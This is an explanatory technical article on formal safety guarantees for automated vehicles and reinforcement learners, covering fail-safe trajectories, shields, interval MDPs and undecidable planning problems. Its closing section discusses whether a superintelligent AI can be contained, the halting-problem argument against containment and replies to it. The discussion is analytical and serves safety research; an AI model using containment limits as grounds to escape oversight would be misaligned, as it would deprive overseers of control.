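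*Algorithmic Ethics* also points out that Mobileye wrote the rules as equations of motion rather than in formal logic, so nobody could derive their logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly fills this gap by translating RSS into the language of the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proving that no longitudinal collisions (those between cars in the same lane) occur. It also turns the verified model into Python code by steps that preserve the proof, so researchers can compare the model with a driving simulation.

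Both methods leave out behaviour for which another road user would be solely responsible. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts that no car can ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour alone, and notes that Althoff's group makes the same exclusion. The methods differ in when the reasoning happens. Engineers prove the RSS distance rule once, and the car then only has to evaluate a formula. Pek's software computes the sets afresh for each scene, which takes longer but can find an escape into the next lane when braking would come too late.

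### Objections

Five British academics commented on the *Nature Machine Intelligence* article in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a study looking at new algorithm*. Benjamin Heydecker, who studies transport, expected low speeds and stop-and-go driving. John McDermid, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, noted that in one of the published examples the car would be on a fail-safe trajectory more than half the time, which he thought could be a nuisance to other road users and even unsafe. But Althoff says in TUM's press release that the simulations showed no loss of driving performance. The 1.6% failure rate on the Munich route supports his claim for ordinary traffic, while McDermid's example comes from a scenario the researchers chose because it was critical.

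Several critics objected more strongly to the assumption that other people obey the law. Ron Chrisley, a cognitive scientist, wrote that it would be "cold comfort" to a victim's family to hear that the car had not caused a collision it could have avoided. The software stops assuming that a rule will be followed once someone breaks it, but this only partly answers the objection, because the violation may come too late for the car to react. Chrisley also objected to restricting the car to lawful paths even when a harmless infraction would prevent a serious crash. A case from the Munich drive supports this objection. When a pedestrian stepped into the road, the software found no new fail-safe trajectory that would stop the car in its lane, while the human driver moved slightly into the oncoming lane and passed.

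Perception is the largest gap in the proof. The sets allow for errors in measured positions and speeds, but only for objects that the sensors have detected. McDermid pointed out that a car may mistake one kind of object for another or see one vehicle where there are two. If the planner and the safety software use the same sensors, both will act on the same mistake, as with the cruise control that read 60 metres instead of 20.

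Objects that the car can't yet see are easier to handle, because the software can assume that they are there. Pek places imaginary road users at the edge of the sensors' view. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) treats hidden areas in more detail and shows the drawbacks of the extra safety. A gentle emergency stop takes longer, so the software must predict further ahead, the sets grow, and more plans fail the check. The paper uses braking at 4 m/s² as a compromise. Stopping from 14 metres per second then takes 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.75 seconds at 8 m/s².

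The computer scientist Harold Thimbleby doubted that a stationary car is always safe, for example on a motorway. In the proof, a stopped car is safe because the drivers behind it are assumed to keep their distance. He also saw a large gap between the equations and a program that can control a car. The 14 unexplained failures of the trajectory program in Munich illustrate this gap, although they caused false alarms rather than missed dangers. Pek and colleagues say their prototypes have only a few thousand lines of code, few enough for companies to check with a model checker.

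### Fail-safe trajectories in later planners

Later systems combine the same checks with more complicated ways of choosing a manoeuvre. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), a car has several programs for different driving behaviours, and each must supply a fail-safe trajectory with its plan. A verifier checks this trajectory against worst-case predictions of where other road users could be. If the plan fails or becomes too risky, the car can switch to the fail-safe trajectory.

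In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions. The software predicts other vehicles' most likely trajectories to help discard plans that would break traffic rules, and computes their full reachable sets to determine which states the car must avoid. In parallel, it computes fail-safe manoeuvres that lead to a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely. The guarantee covers the language model's decisions because the software checks them against the reachable sets, but it holds only as long as those sets contain everything that other road users do.

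## Reinforcement learners whose unsafe actions are blocked

Pek's safety software works with any planner because it checks each manoeuvre rather than the program that proposed it. Checking actions in this way also helps with agents that learn while they operate. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward in the long run. The policy can change after every step, so a proof about one version may not hold for the next. The agent also has to try actions with unknown results to find better ones, and some of these may be dangerous.

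A shield, computed in advance from a model of the environment, blocks an agent's dangerous actions, so the agent's behaviour is safe in the model whatever it learns. Designers can also penalise accidents with a large negative reward, but the agent then needs some accidents to learn from, and it may keep causing them if its other rewards are high enough.

### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain how to compute a shield. As a small example, take a robot on a grid with a single row of five squares, of which the middle three are hot. At each step the robot can wait or move one square left or right, and it must not spend more than three steps in a row on hot squares. The construction has five steps:

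1. Translate the specification into an automaton. Here it counts the robot's consecutive steps on hot squares, and a fourth step puts it into an error state.
2. Write the environment model as another automaton, which determines what can happen after each action. It can leave out details that don't matter for safety, but it must include everything the real environment might do.
3. Combine the two automata into a product, whose states here are pairs of a square and a count.
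4. Treat the product as a game in which the environment picks any observation that the model allows and the agent picks an action. The agent loses if it ever reaches the error state. To find all losing states, start with the error state and add every state in which each available action could lead to a losing state. Repeat this until there is nothing to add. The remaining states form the winning region W.
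5. In each state s, permit only the actions that cannot lead out of W:

permitted(s) = {a : every possible next state after a is in W}

Apart from the error state, the example has one losing state that the robot could reach, which is the middle square with a count of three. The robot has not broken the rule yet, but it will still be on a hot square at the next step, whatever it does. The shield blocks every action that leads there:

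| Square | Consecutive steps on hot squares | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | wait, right |
| 2 | 1 | left, wait, right |
| 2 | 2 | left, wait |
| 2 | 3 | left |
| 3 | 2 | left, right |

The entries for squares 4 and 5 mirror those for squares 2 and 1. The robot can cross the hot squares, but only if it doesn't wait on the way.

The safety proof, like Pek's, is by induction. The agent starts in W, every permitted action keeps it in W, and every state in W has at least one permitted action. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model.

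One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second whether it is open or closed. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. The product has 602 states, and the resulting shield blocks opening the valve above 93 litres. From 93 litres, three seconds at the highest inflow bring the tank to 99 litres, but from 94 litres they would fill it. Within these limits the agent can learn to save energy, even though its designers don't know how the heater's consumption depends on the water level.

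### Learning behind a shield

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, or it can let the agent choose and then replace any unsafe action with a safe one. A shield that replaces actions also works with a policy that has already been trained. However, it has to stay in place after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces.

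Alshiekh and colleagues tested such a shield on a 9-by-9 grid with walls and four bombs. A robot had to visit coloured regions in a fixed order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The shield took two seconds to compute. Only unshielded robots received negative rewards, and the shielded robot tended to learn faster because each correction taught it about at least two actions. An unshielded robot with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest score. In another test, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. It never crashed with a shield, but an unshielded car was still crashing when the experiment ended.

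In the grid tests, the researchers had a precise model of the environment, so the results support the method for accurately modeled environments but don't show how it performs when the model is wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach but consider it unavoidable.

### Small risks that add up

Suppose the floor in the row of five squares is slippery, so that a move can fail and leave the robot where it was. The robot might then fail to get off a hot square three times in a row, so every hot square is a losing state and the shield never lets the robot leave square 1. Even if only one move in a thousand fails, and an attempt to cross would break the rule only about 0.2% of the time, the shield blocks it because the game treats every possible event as a threat.

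A probabilistic shield uses an MDP and blocks only actions whose risk exceeds a threshold. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present TempestPy, a library that connects such shields to common learning software. It calculates the risk of action a in state s as

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

where m(s′) is the lowest probability, over all policies, of ever reaching an unsafe state from s′. The designer has to write the model and a function that translates the agent's observations into the model's states, so this kind of shield doesn't suit agents that cannot observe the state.

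The formula includes later dangers, but it assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible after the present action. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut that carries a 0.1% risk of a crash, and it can always return to a completely safe route afterwards. A shield with a threshold of 0.1% permits the shortcut every time, because each calculation treats it as the last risk the robot will take. If the robot takes the shortcut 100 times, the probability of a crash is

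1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. After 1,000 times it is 63%.

### Which shields bound the total risk

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that this problem has no perfect solution. In a version of the paper's example, a robot enters a left or a right room with equal probability. Each room has a safe door and a fatal one, and the specification allows a total risk of 50%. A policy that takes the fatal door in only one room, whether left or right, exactly meets the limit, but a policy that takes it in both rooms is always fatal.

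When the robot approaches the fatal door in the left room, its actions so far don't show what it would have done in the right room. If the shield blocks the door, it interferes with a policy that meets the limit. If it permits the door, it has to block the other fatal door, which interferes with a different policy that meets the limit. Heck and colleagues show that such cases exist for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, so no shield can both keep all policies within such a limit and avoid interfering with those that already meet it. With a limit of 0, the shield from the safety game does both.

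Shields that compare each action with a fixed threshold give no bound on total risk. Heck and colleagues examine three alternatives that take the agent's history into account:

- An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have taken the safest actions on all the paths it didn't follow. It never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it doesn't bound the total risk for other policies.
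- A pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have taken the most dangerous actions on those paths. It does bound the total risk, but in the experiments it permitted no more than the classical shield, which accepts no avoidable risk.
- A constructed shield starts with only the safest actions and adds choices from a log of the agent's behaviour, one at a time. After each addition, a program calculates the risk of the worst policy that the shield would now permit, and it keeps the addition only if this risk is within the limit. The total risk therefore stays bounded.

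In the example with two rooms, the constructed shield permits whichever fatal door comes first in the log and blocks the other. The shield can also grow while the agent operates, provided it changes only between episodes, which are complete runs of the task. If it changed at every step, it could permit the fatal door in whichever room the robot entered, which would make the total risk 100%.

The tests included a drone making deliveries. The agent had learned without regard to safety, and without a shield it reached an unsafe state with probability 24.0%. The shields differed in the resulting risk and in the share of actions they permitted:

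| Shield | Risk, limit 1% | Actions permitted, limit 1% | Risk, limit 20% | Actions permitted, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0% | 20.7% | 0% | 20.7% |
| Fixed allowance for added risk at each step | 0.1% | 21.1% | 24.0% | 100% |
| Constructed from a log | 1.0% | 21.8% | 20.0% | 65.6% |
| Constructed during operation | 0.9% | 21.4% | 16.0% | 53.8% |

With a limit of 20%, the constructed shields gave this agent far more freedom than the classical shield did and kept their guarantee. With a limit of 1%, they gave it almost no extra freedom. The shield with a fixed allowance blocked nothing at the 20% limit, so the agent exceeded that limit. All these results assume that the probabilities in the MDP are exactly right.

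### Estimating the probabilities

Designers who don't know the probabilities can estimate them from data. Suppose an agent has taken an action N times in the same state and counted how often each next state followed. By a result called Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability of a given next state then lies, with probability at least 1 − γ, within

√( ln(2/γ) / (2N) )

of the observed frequency. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, use such bounds to build an interval model that contains the true MDP with a chosen level of confidence. They assume that they know which transitions are possible, though not how likely each one is. All the intervals have to be correct at once, so each needs a smaller γ. With 1,000 transitions instead of one, the intervals at 95% confidence become about 70% wider.

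Measuring how often a dangerous event happens can require letting it happen many times. The delivery robot on its dry road needed a crash probability of at most about 0.016 per step to keep its total risk below 2%. If it crashes in 1% of test steps, the distance in the formula must be at most about 0.0063 for the whole interval to lie below 0.016. At 95% confidence, this takes about 46,000 steps, including about 460 crashes. A simulator can produce crashes easily, but the interval then applies to the simulator, not the road.

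Worst-case value iteration calculates what a policy can guarantee in an interval model. To minimise the risk of an accident, it starts with a risk of 1 for unsafe states and 0 for all others. It then repeatedly updates the risk of every other state:

x(s) ← min over a of [ max over P of Σ P(s′) · x(s′) ]

The minimum is over the agent's actions and the maximum is over all probabilities within the intervals. To find the maximum, the program first gives each next state the lowest probability its interval allows. It then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous next states first, up to each one's upper limit. For the delivery robot that always drives, with a crash probability between 0.01 and 0.03, successive updates give 0.03, 0.0351 and 0.0360, approaching the worst-case risk of 3.6% calculated earlier.

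Suilen and colleagues alternate between these calculations and data collection. After each batch of data, their program updates the intervals and computes a policy and its worst-case value. If the value is not good enough, the agent collects more data, using a policy that tries promising actions by assuming the best probabilities within the intervals. Designers can stop at any time and use the latest policy. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the worst-case approach to shields. It computes a shield on a finite abstraction that keeps only what matters for safety, then analyses the shield's soundness on the full model for different choices of the uncertain probabilities.

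### When the probabilities change

The confidence level assumes that all samples come from the same unchanging process. If the environment changes, Suilen and colleagues write, guarantees of this kind "lose all meaning". They therefore offer another way to update the intervals. Each bound carries a weight n, which represents the number of earlier observations behind it. After N new observations, k of them successes, the update is

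new bound = (n · old bound + k) / (n + N)

Suppose the interval for the probability that a robot's grip holds is 0.7 to 0.9, with n = 10, and the grip then holds in only three of ten attempts. The new interval is 0.5 to 0.6. Normally, n grows with every observation. With n = 1,000, the same ten attempts would lower the bottom of the interval only from 0.7 to 0.696. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap n when they expect the environment to change. They also use a smaller n when new data contradict the old interval.

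This method adapts quickly but gives up the guarantee. If the true probability has fallen to 0.3, the interval from 0.5 to 0.6 doesn't contain it. Two more batches with the same result and the same n would give an interval from 0.35 to 0.375, which still excludes 0.3. In the meantime, a policy that is safe for every value in the interval may be unsafe in the actual environment.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach the end of a chain of 30 states. One action moved it forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise sent it back to the start, and another had these probabilities reversed. With the right action, the agent needs about 69 steps on average. The researchers swapped the probabilities after 100 to 100,000 runs, so that an agent that kept using its old action would need more than 10³⁷ steps. Of the methods they compared, only the updating intervals led to optimal policies both before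 and after the swap. Lower caps on n led to faster recovery.

A statistical guarantee can survive change if someone can limit its speed. Let a probability change by at most ε per step. The average over the last N steps then differs from the present value by at most about εN/2, so the possible error becomes

√( ln(2/γ) / (2N) ) + εN/2

A larger sample reduces the first term but increases the second, because it includes more outdated data. Suppose the delivery robot's crash probability can drift by one percentage point in 100,000 steps. At 95% confidence, the best sample is about the last 57,000 steps, with a possible error of about 0.0085. Certification needed an error of at most 0.0063, so this bound could not certify the robot, however long it drove. The limit ε is also an assumption about the environment, and past data can't prove that the effects of future weather will stay within it.

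### A shield that adapts during training

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent, its interval model and its shield improve together. They assume a static environment and a known list of possible transitions. In their standard set-up, the process is:

1. The agent learns for 1,000 episodes, while the software counts how often each transition occurs.
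2. The software updates the intervals by the method of Suilen and colleagues.
3. PRISM calculates, for each action, the worst-case probability of remaining safe for the next 100 steps if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The new shield permits actions for which this is at least 95%.
4. In a state where no action reaches 95%, the shield permits the safest action and any others within one percentage point of it.

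At each step, the agent has a 5% chance of ignoring the shield and picking any action at random. Without this exception, the shield could block a safe action because there was too little data about it, and the agent would never collect more. As a result, the shield doesn't guarantee safety during training.

The researchers tested 21 configurations in five simulated environments and repeated each run 100 times. The next table compares the final policies with those of an unshielded agent that only received penalties for accidents. The percentages are the probabilities that an episode becomes unsafe:

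| Environment | Reward, no shield | Unsafe, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Unsafe, adaptive shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding another aircraft | 14.36 | 7.3% | 14.89 | 8.3% |
| Passing a predator | 6.62 | 9.0% | 5.27 | 4.5% |
| Avoiding sinkholes | 65.62 | 3.7% | 57.05 | 3.6% |
| Choosing between two roads | 9.57 | 40.1% | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Visiting points near a gravity well | 30.35 | 99.2% | 8.27 | 3.9% |

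The shield made a great difference in the last two environments, where risky behaviour earned high rewards. Near the gravity well, the unshielded agent pursued those rewards even though it was almost certain to crash and be penalised. The shielded agent earned less there, partly because its shield was computed from imprecise probability estimates. A shield computed from the true probabilities raised its reward to 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe.

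With the other aircraft, the shielded policy was slightly less safe than the unshielded one and missed the intended 95%. That aircraft changed altitude at random, so its behaviour took more data to learn than a fixed obstacle's would. Most of the time the shield found no action that reached 95% and had to use step 4. The agent also kept to the first tolerable route it found, because the intervals for less familiar routes were still wide, which made those routes look more dangerous.

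In the example with two roads, each road takes 100 steps, and the more rewarding one can lead to an accident at any step, so its risk accumulates. When the shield calculated risk over 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. When the calculation covered 100 steps, the agent took the safe road. Even a long calculation doesn't bound total risk in general, because this shield doesn't count the risks the agent has already taken.

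### When the world leaves the model

The water tank's shield can fail if the environment does something that its model excludes. Suppose higher pressure in the pipe raises the inflow to 3 litres per second. The agent opens the valve at 93 litres, as the shield permits, and with no outflow the tank passes 100 litres within three seconds. In the game from which Alshiekh and colleagues compute the shield, the agent wins automatically once the environment departs from the model, so the shield blocks nothing from then on.

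Nathan Fulton and André Platzer (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, add a monitor that detects such departures. They start from a theorem that certain actions are safe in a model of the system's motion. From the same model they derive a formula that compares each observed state with the previous one. For the tank, the formula for one second would be

- valve open: 0 ≤ new level − old level ≤ 2
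- valve closed: −1 ≤ new level − old level ≤ 0

As long as the observations satisfy the formula, the agent chooses only among the actions that the theorem covers, and it remains safe while it learns. Once an observation violates the formula, the theorem no longer shows that any action is safe, and the agent may try other actions. In one version, it receives rewards for returning to states that the model describes, but it has no guarantee of safety on the way.

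The monitor can raise the alarm only after the system has departed from the model. At 3 litres per second, the tank goes from 93 to 96 litres before the first comparison shows that the model is wrong. If the agent then leaves the valve open for the required two further seconds, the tank overflows. If it closes the valve at once, it breaks the rule about wear. No remaining action satisfies the whole specification, so designers need to decide beforehand which rule matters more. They could also have allowed for 3 litres per second from the start. The shield would then have blocked opening the valve above 90 litres, and the agent could have obeyed both rules.

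Changes in probabilities take longer to detect, because no single observation contradicts a probability. If the delivery robot's crash probability rises from 1% to 3% per step, the expected number of crashes in 300 steps rises from three to nine. A monitor would need to record several crashes before it could distinguish the new rate from bad luck at the old one.

When every action in a state exceeds the risk threshold, TempestPy by default permits the least risky ones. Users can also specify a fixed replacement, such as braking. Both are sensible, but they depend on the model too.

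### Several agents with interests of their own

Other drones or cars also make choices, and may do so at the same moment as the agent. One cautious approach is to treat them all as opponents. TempestPy can compute shields for turn-based games in which everyone outside the protected group acts as harmfully as possible. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) analyses games in which players choose simultaneously and the probabilities of the outcomes are known only to lie within intervals.

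They call the imaginary player who chooses these probabilities nature. In a game between two players with opposite aims, nature sides with the opponent of the player who needs the guarantee. The two act as one, so the problem becomes an ordinary two-player game. A proof might show, for instance, that a drone reaches its target with probability at least 95%, whatever another aircraft does and wherever the true probabilities lie within the intervals. He and Parker added the method to the model checker PRISM-games and report that it performs about as well on these games as on games with exact probabilities.

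Most agents have interests that partly agree. For games between such agents, He and Parker use the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A robust equilibrium must remain one for all probabilities within the intervals, and there may be none. For example, suppose one agent can choose between a certain reward of 0.5 and a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. It should gamble if the probability is 0.6 but not if it is 0.4, whatever the other agents do, so no single strategy is best for both values and the game has no robust equilibrium.

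Where robust equilibria exist, He and Parker look for the one with the highest total reward for all players, assuming that nature tries to minimize this total. The calculated rewards depend on the other agents following their parts of the equilibrium. Another company's drone may do something else if it runs different software. Designers who can't rely on the other agents have to treat them as opponents, and may then find that no strategy guarantees enough safety.

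## Hidden information and undecidable questions

Most of the shields described so far need the state of the environment as input to determine which actions to permit. But a robot approaching a door may be unable to tell whether something blocks the way beyond the door. It has to estimate the probability of an obstacle from an unreliable sensor, then enter, look again or take another route. Researchers model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Some questions about POMDPs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case.

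### Acting on a belief state

A POMDP is an MDP with a set of observations added. For each state s and observation z, it gives the probability O(z | s) that the agent observes z when the environment is in s. The agent starts with a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to each state. After it takes action a and observes z, its new belief state is

b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / c

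The sum over all states s gives the probability that the action led to s′, before accounting for the observation. Multiplying by O(z | s′) weights this probability by how likely the observation z is in s′. Dividing by c, the total of these products over all s′, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that one door in ten is blocked. The sensor reports "clear" with probability 0.9 if the door is clear and 0.2 if it is blocked. Looking at a door doesn't change it, so after a report of "clear" the update gives

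b(blocked) = 0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 ≈ 0.024

The designers have proved that the robot enters only if it calculates a risk below 5%:

G (enter → b(blocked) < 0.05)

At 2.4%, the robot goes in. Suppose building work then blocks half the doors. The probability that a door is blocked after "clear" is now 0.1 / 0.55, or about 18%, but the robot still assumes that one door in ten is blocked, so it calculates 2.4% and enters. It obeys its proved rule at every door while taking more than seven times the risk it calculates. Like the cruise control's formula, the robot's formula restricts only what the agent does given its own estimate.

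The robot could notice the change if it kept a record of its sensor readings. The sensor reports "clear" at 83% of doors when one in ten is blocked, but at only 55% when half are blocked. This difference becomes easy to detect over a few dozen doors.

Even with a correct model, an agent usually does worse when some information is hidden. Volk and colleagues changed their board game so that someone secretly steals fruit from the trees before the start. A player who could see the trees would win with probability 0.666, compared with 0.660 for one who can't. Without the thief, hiding the trees makes no difference, because the player can keep count of the fruit.

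### Why no algorithm can settle every planning problem

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that, if plans can be of any length, it is undecidable whether a POMDP has a plan that reaches a goal with a probability above a given threshold. This means that no algorithm gives the right answer in finite time for every POMDP. They proved similar results for plans that must avoid certain states. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that the problem is undecidable even in the simplest case, where the agent observes nothing.

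The proof builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every computer program and input, whether the program eventually halts. If we could turn any program into a POMDP in which a good plan exists exactly when the program halts, an algorithm that decides whether a good plan exists would also solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm can exist.

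In this POMDP the agent observes nothing, so its plan is a fixed list of actions, which we can read as a text. The plan succeeds with high probability only if the text contains every step of the program's run until it halts. The environment has to check the text for mistakes using finitely many states, although the numbers in the program's memory can grow without limit. If the text represents a number by n copies of the letter *a* and later by m copies of *b*, the environment must check that n = m even when the numbers are too large for it to count.

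Richard Lipton, who worked out one of the proofs with Anne Condon, explains how random choices solve this problem in *the unbounded power of randomness* (2009). He credits the idea to the mathematician Freivalds. In outline, the environment does the following:

1. It checks that n and m leave the same remainder when divided by 1,000, which takes only a fixed amount of memory. If they don't, the plan fails.
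2. It flips a coin for every letter. If all the coins for *a* come up heads and those for *b* don't, *a* scores a point. In the opposite case, *b* scores.
3. The plan repeats the text, and the environment repeats the coin flips, until one letter has 100 points.
4. If the other letter has none, the plan fails. Otherwise it passes.

If n = m, both letters are equally likely to score each point, so a result of 100 to 0 is almost impossible. If n and m differ, they differ by at least 1,000, so the letter with fewer copies is at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely to score each point, and the result is almost certainly 100 to 0. The agent can't exploit lucky coin flips, because it never sees them.

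A program that tries all plans in order of length will eventually find a good plan if one exists. If none exists, the program keeps searching, and no improved version can detect every such case. Storm therefore calculates a lower and an upper bound on the best probability of success. In the board game with the thief, the two bounds agree to five decimal places, but no method can guarantee this for every POMDP.

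The difficulty comes from the hidden state. *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* notes that when the agent can see the state and the MDP lists its states explicitly, a computer can solve the corresponding problem in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the MDP's size.

### Questions that algorithms can answer

Designers can make the problem decidable by limiting the number of steps. This leaves finitely many plans to compare, though their number grows quickly. A robot with two actions and two possible observations at each step has 2³¹ plans for five steps, or about two billion, and 2¹⁰²³ for ten steps, a number with 308 digits. Good algorithms avoid comparing every plan, but the problem remains hard. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman and colleagues, 1998) classifies several restricted versions. The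 easiest can be solved in polynomial time, while the hardest are PSPACE-complete, and every known method for solving those can take exponential time.

Another option is to limit the agent's memory. Suppose the robot looks at each door twice, enters if both reports are "clear", and otherwise takes another route. It only has to remember whether the first report was "clear". An agent with k memory states in an environment with n states forms a Markov chain with at most k × n states, and a verifier can calculate its risk by solving one equation per state, as for the delivery robot. If p is the share of doors that are blocked and the sensor's errors are independent, the risk at a door the robot enters is

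0.04p / (0.04p + 0.81(1 − p))

This risk is about 0.5% when one door in ten is blocked and 4.7% when half are. It stays below 5% until about 51% of doors are blocked, so this policy would have remained within the limit during the building work. However, the robot now turns away from 19% of clear doors instead of 10%. The result also assumes that the sensor's errors on the two looks are independent. If a sheet of glass causes the same error each time, the second look adds no information and the risk is 18% again.

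Checking a given policy with little memory is easy, but finding a good one may be hard. A goal is limit-sure if the agent can bring the probability of reaching it as close to 1 as desired. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that deciding whether policies with little memory can achieve this is NP-complete. Solutions to NP-complete problems can be checked quickly, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. Even if a search finds no suitable policy, one with slightly more memory might succeed.

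Algorithms can also determine whether an agent can reach its goal with probability 1 while having no chance of entering a forbidden state. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, note that this problem takes exponential time in the worst case. It is decidable because the exact probabilities don't matter. If a policy meets both requirements from one belief state, some policy also meets them from every other belief state with the same set of possible states. An algorithm therefore only has to consider these sets, which are finite in number, rather than the infinitely many belief states.

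### Shields that track sets of states

Carr and colleagues use this fact to build shields for learning agents that cannot see the state. The shield starts with the set B of states the environment might be in. After each action a and observation z, it replaces B with

B′ = {s′ : some s in B can lead to s′ under a, and s′ can produce z}

The shield permits an action only if every set of states that might result is winning, meaning that the agent could still avoid all forbidden states and reach its goal with probability 1. The construction resembles the one for ordinary shields, except that it uses sets of states instead of single states.

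The shield needs a model of which transitions are possible, but not of how likely they are. For avoiding forbidden states, the model must include every transition that can occur, and it may include some that never do. For reaching the goal, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because otherwise the shield might depend on a route that doesn't exist. The agent must also keep trying every permitted action from time to time, and nobody can say in advance how long it will take to reach the goal.

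At the robot's door, this shield would never let the robot enter, because a blocked door sometimes produces the report "clear", so "blocked" stays in the set however often the robot looks. If a better sensor never reports "clear" for a blocked door, a single "clear" report removes "blocked" from the set, and the robot may enter. This guarantee doesn't depend on how many doors are blocked, so building work would not affect it. A dirty lens could break it by making the sensor report "clear" at a blocked door. The shield would then drop the true state from its set and permit the robot to enter.

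Carr and colleagues tested their shields in six simulated grid worlds, which included a maze with hidden traps and a rover with noisy readings of its position and battery. They computed each shield within a few minutes. The table gives the results for a standard learning method called REINFORCE over 5,000 episodes, averaged over the six worlds. Each episode can contain at most one violation:

| Set-up | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
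|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The theorem predicts the zeros, since the shield had a correct list of transitions. More surprisingly, the agents in the last row, which gradually lost their shield, had learned to avoid most of the dangerous actions themselves, though without any guarantee. Carr and colleagues also gave unshielded agents the set of states they might be in. This helped the agents learn, but they still made unsafe choices because the set doesn't show what an action might lead to.

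In the maze, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. The benefit was smaller in a world where the agent had to reach a door while evading a faster robot. The shield seldom intervened there, and most of the moves it blocked would rarely have led to a collision. A random agent still had only an 8% chance of reaching the door. In one episode the shield blocked two of the agent's moves, and the agent used its scanner instead, which narrowed down where the other robot could be.

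### Rice's theorem and the containment of superintelligence

The theorem of Madani and colleagues concerns finding a plan in a known environment, while a result that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 concerns inspecting programs. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it never outputs the number 7. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as having fewer than 1,000 lines, which anyone can check by counting.

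Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this kind of reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to humans, and lets it act otherwise. Their argument begins with programs in general:

1. Suppose that a program called Harm could always determine whether a given program R, run on a given input D, will harm humans.
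2. Take any program T with any input I, and write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program harms humans exactly if T halts.
4. Applying Harm to the new program would therefore reveal whether T halts. Since no algorithm can do this for every T and I, Harm cannot exist.

They extend the argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence by assuming that the machine could simulate any program, that its input is as complex as the state of the world, and that its programming language contains at least one harmful operation. They conclude that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

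This last step is weaker than the rest, because a machine that can simulate any program need not act on the results. A machine that runs whatever program it receives, discards the output and does nothing else would be easy to prove harmless. The conclusion does hold for a machine that carries out any program it receives, including any harmful operations in it, because its inputs then include all the programs from step 2.

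The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge makes a similar objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Engineers want to know about particular programs, and a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is entirely predictable. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. CSER adds that designers could build even a very capable AI so that it doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. It accepts that complex programs may still be hard to predict in practice, and considers this a serious source of risk.

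Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They acknowledge that verification works for highly restricted programs and inputs, but argue that it cannot help with a superintelligence, because problems such as epidemics, poverty and climate change "forbid the limitations" that verification imposes. They offer no proof of this. They also observe that a similar undecidable problem can be solved for programs of any given size, although the method must grow more complex without limit as the programs get larger.

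An earlier version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), called containment impossible. The 2021 article claims this only for "total containment", and adds that in practice people will have to accept an error rate above zero, however small, when they judge whether a machine is harmful. The title of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, leaves out this qualification.

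Undecidability makes some errors unavoidable, but they can all be rejections of harmless programs. A gatekeeper could admit a program only if it comes with a proof of safety. A proof assistant can check a finished proof in finite time. If the proof system is sound, the gatekeeper never admits a program that violates the specification, but it rejects some harmless programs that lack a proof. It fails to meet the definition of containment only because that definition also requires letting every harmless program act.

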